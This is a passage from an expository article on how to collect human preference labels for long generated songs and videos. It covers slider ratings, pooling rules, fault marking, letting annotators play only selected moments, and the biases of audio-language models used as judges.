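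Pinson and Wolf conclude that their viewers used at most the last 9 to 15 seconds. Viewers probably spent some of that time moving the slider, since this took them six to eight seconds after a jump from poor to excellent quality. The training had also encouraged them to respond to rapid changes. The 26-second forgetting model instead describes how much each moment counts when people rate a whole video afterwards.

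The slider's position at the end of a three-minute song is therefore mostly a rating of the last 15 seconds or less. Using it as the score for the whole song would give the ending even more weight than an ordinary vote does.

### Slider and overall ratings from the same people

Bampis and colleagues had 56 people watch videos of at least a minute on a phone, rate each one throughout with an on-screen slider, and then give it an overall rating. The 112 videos, known as the LIVE-Netflix database, showed 14 scenes, each with eight versions of what a viewer might see on a good or bad connection. Some versions froze, some dropped to a lower picture quality, and some did both. Each person watched 88 videos, which produced 4,928 curves of slider ratings over time.

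The plain average of the slider readings correlated well with the overall ratings. Ten-second averages from late in the video generally matched the overall ratings better than earlier ones did, as a recency effect would predict. In videos that froze twice, however, even readings from the last seconds predicted the overall rating poorly. Bampis and colleagues suggest that viewers can remember a very unpleasant event even if it happens early.

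The two kinds of rating may match partly because the same people gave both on the same scale within a minute or so. Someone who has just held a slider at 3 will probably choose something close to 3 afterwards.

The slider readings showed differences that were mostly absent from the overall ratings. Viewers saw at least 15 seconds of normal playback between the playback problems and the overall rating, and many versions got similar overall scores. In the averaged slider readings, the two versions with the most freezing scored significantly worse than four others.

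But for most of the versions, Bampis and colleagues left the readings from before the connection got worse out of the average, so the good opening could no longer make up for the freeze. Some of the extra sensitivity probably came from this choice.

### From two curves to one preference

A researcher can turn slider ratings into a preference label by reducing each output's ratings to one number and labeling the output with the higher number as preferred. Comparing the ratings second by second would make little sense, because two songs don't have matching passages. The same annotator should rate both songs, so that a habit of rating harshly cancels out.

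Engineers use the term "pooling" for reducing a rating curve to a single number. The table shows invented slider ratings, from 0 to 100, for two 60-second outputs.

| Seconds | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 80 | 75 |
| 10–20 | 80 | 75 |
| 20–30 | 30 | 70 |
| 30–40 | 80 | 65 |
| 40–50 | 80 | 60 |
| 50–60 | 80 | 60 |
| Plain mean | **71.7** | 67.5 |
| Worst 10 seconds | 30 | **60** |
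| Final value | **80** | 60 |

A wins on the mean and the final value, but B wins on the worst 10 seconds. If A's bad passage came at the end instead, its mean would stay the same and its final value would fall to 30, so B would win on two of the three rules.

Reaction delay affects these rules differently. If the annotator moved the slider as slowly as Slanina's students did, A's worst 10 seconds would average about 38 instead of 30, because the slider would still be moving down for much of the bad passage. The mean would hardly change, since the slider would also stay low for a while after the music recovers.

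*A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested many such rules on automatic frame-by-frame quality scores, including the mean, the worst tenth of the frames, and a rule under which quality drops quickly and recovers slowly. No rule clearly beat the mean at predicting people's ratings in one collection of videos. Rules that emphasised bad moments did slightly better in another collection, which had more camera movement. The clips lasted only 8 to 10 seconds, so viewers had little to forget.

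This kind of test can't settle which rule is right for songs, because the rules reflect different ideas of what makes a song good. The mean suits background music, but a film studio cares more about the worst 10 seconds, because it can't broadcast a scene in which a face melts. With slider ratings, the researcher chooses one rule for everyone, whereas in an ordinary vote each annotator chooses their own, usually without thinking about it.

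A researcher could fit the pooling rule to people's votes instead of choosing one by hand. The pooled scores would then predict how annotators would have voted anyway, including any extra weight they give to endings, and asking them to vote takes much less work.

Some qualities don't appear in the curve. A song that stays at full volume could get a higher mean rating than one whose quiet verses build to a chorus. An annotator who realises at 2:30 that the song has used the same melody throughout can lower the slider only from that point on. Annotators should therefore vote on the whole song even if they have used a slider.

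### Marking faults and rating sections

Annotators can also record what happens during an output without rating every moment. *GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) had crowdworkers mark faults in 16,356 generated videos. Workers first had to play the whole video. They could then jump to any point, choose a type of fault (such as impossible physics), describe it in their own words and draw a box around it. Afterwards they rated the video's quality and its match to the prompt from 1 to 7.

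Kang and colleagues let workers mark at most five faults per video, so that people would report what an ordinary viewer would notice instead of searching for every flaw. The videos averaged just over three seconds and got about one mark each. At that rate, a three-minute video would get more than 50 marks. A limit of five would save a lot of work, but a video with five bad faults would get the same number of marks as one with twenty.

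The marks predicted the ratings poorly. The share of the video that the boxes covered correlated with quality at only −0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. A small fault on a face can matter more than a large one in the background, and a video without faults can still be dull. Marks are therefore better for explaining a preference label than for replacing it.

The workers marked faults before they rated the video, and looking for faults may have lowered their ratings. Kang and colleagues can't tell whether it did, because they had no group that rated without marking. Annotators who compare songs could vote first and then mark the moments that decided their vote, although some may then look for faults that justify it.

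Another option is to pause playback at the end of each verse or chorus so the annotator can write a one-line note or give a quick rating, then vote on the whole song at the end. With five sections per song and five seconds per rating, this adds 50 seconds to a six-minute comparison of two songs. The annotator can look back at the ratings before voting, so they don't have to rely only on memory to judge the opening of the first song. If the vote doesn't match the section ratings, the annotator may have been judging a quality of the whole song, such as its structure.

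Pausing to rate each section could also change the overall rating. Annotators may average their section ratings, as listeners to the piano recital seemed to do, and give less weight to how the sections fit together.

### What researchers have tried on generated outputs

There is almost no direct evidence that rating during playback improves preference labels for long outputs. No published study appears to have collected slider ratings of generated songs, or of generated videos lasting a minute or more, and checked whether the labels were better.

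*A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) describes listening tests in which people guess whether a human composed the music, choose the better sample or give ratings, and it doesn't mention sliders. Kim and colleagues record when listeners play and pause, but these records can't replace slider ratings, because a listener may pause out of boredom, after reaching a decision or because of an interruption. Psychologists have collected continuous ratings of human-made music, though many of their studies asked about emotional intensity rather than which of two songs people preferred.

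In the closest experiment on generated outputs, *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) had annotators compare videos only five seconds long, one second at a time. It generated both videos in each pair from noisy copies of the same real video, so the same action happened at the same moment in both. In more than 60% of the pairs, each video won at least one segment, which a single overall label would not have shown.

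Labelling 10,000 pairs this way took about as long as giving single verdicts on 30,000. A generator trained on the segment labels scored about as well on picture quality as one trained on single verdicts about ordinary pairs, and its videos had more movement. In ordinary pairs, annotators had tended to favour slow videos because they contained fewer visible faults.

Wu and colleagues then combined each pair's segment labels into one verdict by majority vote and trained another generator on those verdicts. It did no better than a generator trained on annotators' single verdicts about the same kind of pairs. The benefit of judging second by second therefore came from training the generator on which seconds were better, not from a better overall label.

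A developer who wants to train on songs this way would need pairs of songs whose sections correspond, such as two versions of the same song with different singing.

To find out whether a slider improves votes on whole songs, researchers could run the test with early and late garbled singing on two groups of annotators and give only one group a slider. If a song loses more votes from late garbling than from early garbling only in the group without a slider, the slider has reduced the recency effect. The researchers should compare the two groups' votes rather than pooled slider scores, because a pooling rule already reflects their own decision about how much endings matter.

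## Can annotators play less, with selected moments or help from a model?

If full playback costs too much, a team can decide which parts of an output every annotator must play. Bian, Xue and colleagues (2026) set such a rule in *Echo-Infinity* when they compared their video generator with four others. Thirty researchers in video generation judged four-minute videos made from 50 prompts. For each prompt, they saw one unnamed video from each model, in random order, and picked the best of the five. They had to watch the first and last 10 seconds of every video, plus at least 40 seconds of their choice from the middle 220.

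Requiring annotators to play only a quarter of each video reduced the minimum playback from 20 minutes to 5 per choice, and from 500 hours to 125 for the whole study. This is still far more than the few seconds per track that music arenas require.

Seeing both the opening and the ending helps annotators notice drift, a typical fault of generators that build a video piece by piece. In one comparison, rival models changed the number of astronauts and what they were wearing. Annotators who remember the opening can still see a lasting change like that in the final 10 seconds.

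A short fault that comes and goes in the middle is much easier to miss. Suppose a face melts for 5 seconds around the two-minute mark, and the annotator watches one unbroken 40-second stretch chosen at random. The stretch can start anywhere in a 180-second range, and starting points in 45 of those seconds would include at least part of the fault, so the chance of including it is 25%.

Adding annotators doesn't make each one more likely to see a fault. If thirty people each have a 25% chance of seeing it, at least one almost certainly will, but on average only seven or eight will, and the others will vote as if it didn't exist. A team could ask annotators to mark any fault they find, then show the marked moments to everyone before the vote.

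Annotators in this study could also drag the progress bar. If they split their 40 seconds into eight evenly spaced 5-second looks, their chance of seeing any of the fault rises to 36%. With forty evenly spaced 1-second looks, they would always see part of it, because the gaps last only 4.5 seconds. One second is enough to notice a different coat, but perhaps not enough to notice that someone is walking strangely. This works even less well for songs, since a second of audio contains hardly any melody.

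Real annotators don't choose moments at random. One may notice at the end that someone's coat is different and go back to find when it changed, while another may skip to the liveliest scene. Bian and colleagues don't report which parts people watched, or whether the video player enforced the rule.

Their own model won 72% of the votes on four-minute videos, compared with 14% for the runner-up. In a separate test with 30-second videos, which the researchers watched in full, it won 60%. The wider lead on the longer videos may mean that the other models drifted more over four minutes, or that the viewing rule drew attention to the endings, where drift is worst. No one was required to watch the four-minute videos in full, so we can't tell how the shortcut affected the votes. Missed faults are unlikely to have changed the winner here, but they could in a closer comparison.

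Bian and colleagues also generated 24-hour videos and assessed them only by looking at examples. One minute is less than 0.1% of such a video, so a fixed rule of watching one minute would leave almost all of it unseen.

### Letting a model choose the moments

Islam and Song used a model to find the relevant parts of long videos for annotators comparing written answers to questions about them. Each question came from a collection of about 100 hours of video and required evidence from two segments of 10 to 30 minutes each. The answers differed only in visual details, such as the colour of an object or a number on a screen.

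Qwen-3.7-Plus, the model that selected the moments, processed both segments in full as silent video with a transcript. It returned the times where annotators could check each part of the question and each sentence of the reference answer. The website then showed the matching 30-second pieces beside the two answers and underlined the words that differed. Annotators could turn the underlining off.

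Three annotators judged each of 152 pairs and had to explain every choice in at least 20 words. One item in ten was an attention check with an obvious answer. A worker who failed one would have had all their ratings discarded, but workers passed all 40 checks. The study took 87 hours, or about 11 minutes per vote. Playing both segments in full would have taken up to an hour per vote, or 456 hours in total.

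All three annotators gave the same answer on 126 of the 152 pairs, for a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.781, and the majority chose the intended answer on 147. That alpha is much higher than the 0.447 for musicality in CMI-Pref, but this task was also easier to agree on because the questions had correct answers and the underlining showed annotators exactly which claims to check, which isn't possible for the differences between two songs.

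The study also gives little evidence of how often the selecting model misses something important. Islam and Song had used the same model to vet the answers, discarding any set of wrong answers that it couldn't rank correctly from the video, even when given a list of the errors to look for. The remaining errors were therefore ones that this model could detect. The model also chose moments by looking for support for the reference answer, which made it easier for annotators to agree with that answer. A comparison group that watched the full segments would have shown how much these choices mattered.

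### What a selection can hide

Automatic selection can miss the evidence needed to judge an answer. In another part of the same work, Islam and Song asked AI models to judge the answers using frames that a search program had picked from the whole 100-hour collection. They examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong. In about 61% of these cases, the search had not found the deciding evidence. In another 15%, it had found the right 30 seconds, but the roughly two frames it took from them missed the deciding moment.

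In one documentary, an on-screen label identified a shark as a spiny dogfish. None of the 128 frames given to the judges showed the label, and all four chose the wrong answer after relying on a transcript that named another species. Searching 100 hours is harder than searching two segments, and much harder than searching a three-minute song, but an annotator given the same frames could not have known that the label existed.

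High agreement can't reveal this kind of mistake, because every annotator gets the same selection and misses the same passages.

Selected moments can also mislead annotators about how common a fault is. If the model always picks the three worst moments, a song with three glitches sounds as bad as one with thirty. Adding a few moments chosen at random would give annotators a better idea of what the song is usually like.

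To find out what the model leaves out, a team can have other annotators play a random sample of pairs in full, without knowing which moments the model selected. After voting, the annotators note the moment that decided their choice, or say that it depended on the whole song. The team then counts how many choices depended on a moment the model didn't select or on the whole song.

For 100 pairs of three-minute songs, this check takes 10 hours of playback. If the selection omits the deciding moment in 20 pairs, the true omission rate is probably between 12% and 28%. If it omits the moment in none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The sample has to be random, because checking only the pairs that the model marked as difficult would leave out those where it failed to detect a fault and marked nothing as difficult.

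### Can a model cast the vote?

Some researchers replace human votes with an audio-language model, which takes a recording and a written question and answers in text. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested five openly available models as judges of generated music. Most of its tests used clips of up to 30 seconds that experts had already rated.

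To test the effect of order, they cropped 600 pairs of clips to 12 seconds and had each judge choose the better clip in every pair twice, once in each order. A judge that responds to quality should pick the same clip both times, but the four smaller judges picked the same position in 69% to 99% of pairs, and one of them chose the second clip almost every time. Qwen3-Omni, the largest judge, picked the same position in only 25% of pairs. After averaging over both orders, its preferences agreed with the experts' ratings 67% of the time.

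The order of the clips affected Qwen3-Omni's choices more when the clips came from SongEval's full-length songs. It picked the same position in both orders for 54% of pairs, about as often as random guessing would.

The judges rated 12-second crops much as they rated the complete 30-second clips, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. This may mean that 12 seconds contained most of what mattered in a clip, or that the judges made little use of the rest. Either way, we can't tell from this result whether 12 seconds is enough to judge a three-minute song.

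The judges' quality ratings also depended on things other than the music. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired clips with the wrong prompts, Qwen3-Omni's ratings of musical quality fell by about one point on a five-point scale, although the audio hadn't changed. Across three wordings of the instruction, its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.13 to 0.31, while a single expert's ratings correlated at 0.61 with the average of the other experts'. Larger commercial models may do better, but a team should run the same tests before trusting one.

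### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni to build CMI-Pref-Pseudo, a much larger companion to their human dataset. The model compared 129,545 pairs of generated tracks in both orders. On musicality, the track labelled A won 52% of comparisons when it came first and 59% when it came second. Ma and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders, for musicality and for following the prompt, which left about 110,000. People would have needed about 1,400 hours to judge that many at the average listening time of the human annotators.

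This filter removes verdicts that depended on order, but it keeps any mistake that the judge makes in both orders. A judge that always picks the louder track would pass every time. When Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3-Omni twice on CMI-Pref's test pairs, it gave the same musicality verdict 94% of the time but matched the human votes only 60% of the time.

In Islam and Song's results, a stronger judge, Qwen-3.8-Max, chose the intended answer in both orders for 68% of pairs, chose the wrong one in both orders for 17%, and changed its choice when the order was swapped for the remaining 15%. Keeping only the consistent verdicts would raise its accuracy from about 75% to 80%.

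Some of the repeated mistakes in CMI-Pref-Pseudo may come from mixing up musicality with following the prompt. The same track won on both in 91% of the machine's judgments, compared with 82% of human votes. This fits what happened when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave the same judge the wrong prompts.

Machine labels can still be useful for training. A reward model trained only on CMI-Pref-Pseudo matched 71% of the human musicality votes, more than the judge that supplied its labels. Training on many labels probably averaged out some of the judge's random errors, though it can't average out a bias they all share. Ma and colleagues then trained the model further on about 3,500 human-labelled pairs, and it matched 77.8%, compared with 75.0% for a model trained on human labels alone. That difference is 14 of the 500 test pairs, which could be chance, and it almost disappeared when the researchers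 treated the machine labels as certain instead of 90% certain.

All these match rates measure agreement with human votes, including votes from annotators who stopped early. A judge that processed only the openings could therefore match more votes than one that processed both songs in full and always chose the better one. To avoid picking the wrong judge, researchers need a test set of votes from people who played both outputs to the end.

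### Three ways to divide the work

A model can judge the easy pairs, judge every pair while people check a sample, or point annotators to the moments worth playing. The table compares the human playback time these options require for 1,000 pairs of three-minute songs, assuming one human vote per judged pair.

| Division of labour | Human playback |
|---|---|
| People play every pair in full | 100 hours |
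| A model settles the 300 easiest pairs and people judge the rest | 70 hours |
| A model votes on every pair and people also judge a random 100 | 10 hours |
| A model selects 60 seconds of each song and people judge every pair | 33 hours |

Letting a model settle the easy pairs has the most support, at least when the differences are large. TuneJury, for example, was almost always right on the pairs where its two scores were furthest apart. For video, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores for generated videos with three annotators' ratings in *LoCoT2V-Bench*. The correlation was 0.71 for picture quality, but only 0.47 for whether characters stayed consistent and 0.49 for how well the story flowed. A model is therefore more reliable for screening out a badly blurred video than for deciding which of two clear ones tells a better story.

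The main danger is that a pair may look easy because the model missed something. A song with a superb opening and a ruined ending could win by a wide margin in the model's scores, and no annotator would hear the ending. People should therefore judge a random sample of the supposedly easy pairs as well. The savings will shrink as generators improve and fewer pairs are easy.

A ranking based on the labels must include the pairs that the model settled. Suppose generator A wins 240 of the 300 easy pairs settled by the model and 350 of the 700 hard pairs judged by people. Its overall win rate is 59%, but it would be 50% from the human votes alone, because they leave out the easy pairs, most of which A won.

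Having the model vote on every pair seems to save the most time, but the result may be much less precise than readers would expect from 1,000 votes. Suppose the model votes on 1,000 pairs and people check 100 of them, choosing generator A in 56. The model chose A in 64 of those 100 pairs but in only 60% of the full 1,000, so the sample probably contains slightly too many pairs that favour A. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting part of the 4-point difference from people's 56%. If the model matches people's votes three times in four, subtracting about half works best, which gives an estimate of 54%.

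That correction reduces the margin of error only from about 9.8 percentage points to 8.6, as if people had judged 129 pairs instead of 100. Human votes on all 1,000 pairs would reduce it to 3.1. A better judge would help more, but noise in individual votes on music limits the gain. If CMI-Pref's annotators make independent mistakes, even a judge that always picked the better song would match only about 85% of their votes. Combining that judge with 100 human votes would be about as precise as using 180 human votes alone.

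If researchers skip the correction and just count the model's thousand votes, the margin of error looks small, but any bias in the judge carries over into the ranking. Model votes are therefore a poor way to separate two close generators. There is better evidence for using them in the first stage of training a reward model, since human labels can later correct some of their mistakes.

If annotators play only selected moments, they still vote on every pair, and playback falls by two-thirds. With the 10-hour check on 100 full pairs, the total is 43 hours. Selecting moments is the least tested of the three options for generated songs and videos, because Islam and Song's annotators were checking facts in written answers. A model that looks for faults may select a garbled line but leave out the chorus that makes someone love the song.

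A safer version would leave both songs complete and mark the selected moments on the progress bar. Annotators could go straight to a marked change of voice at 2:10, then play whatever else they needed. They would probably save less time than with fixed clips, but they could still find faults that the model had missed. The playback log would record how often they listened outside the marked moments.
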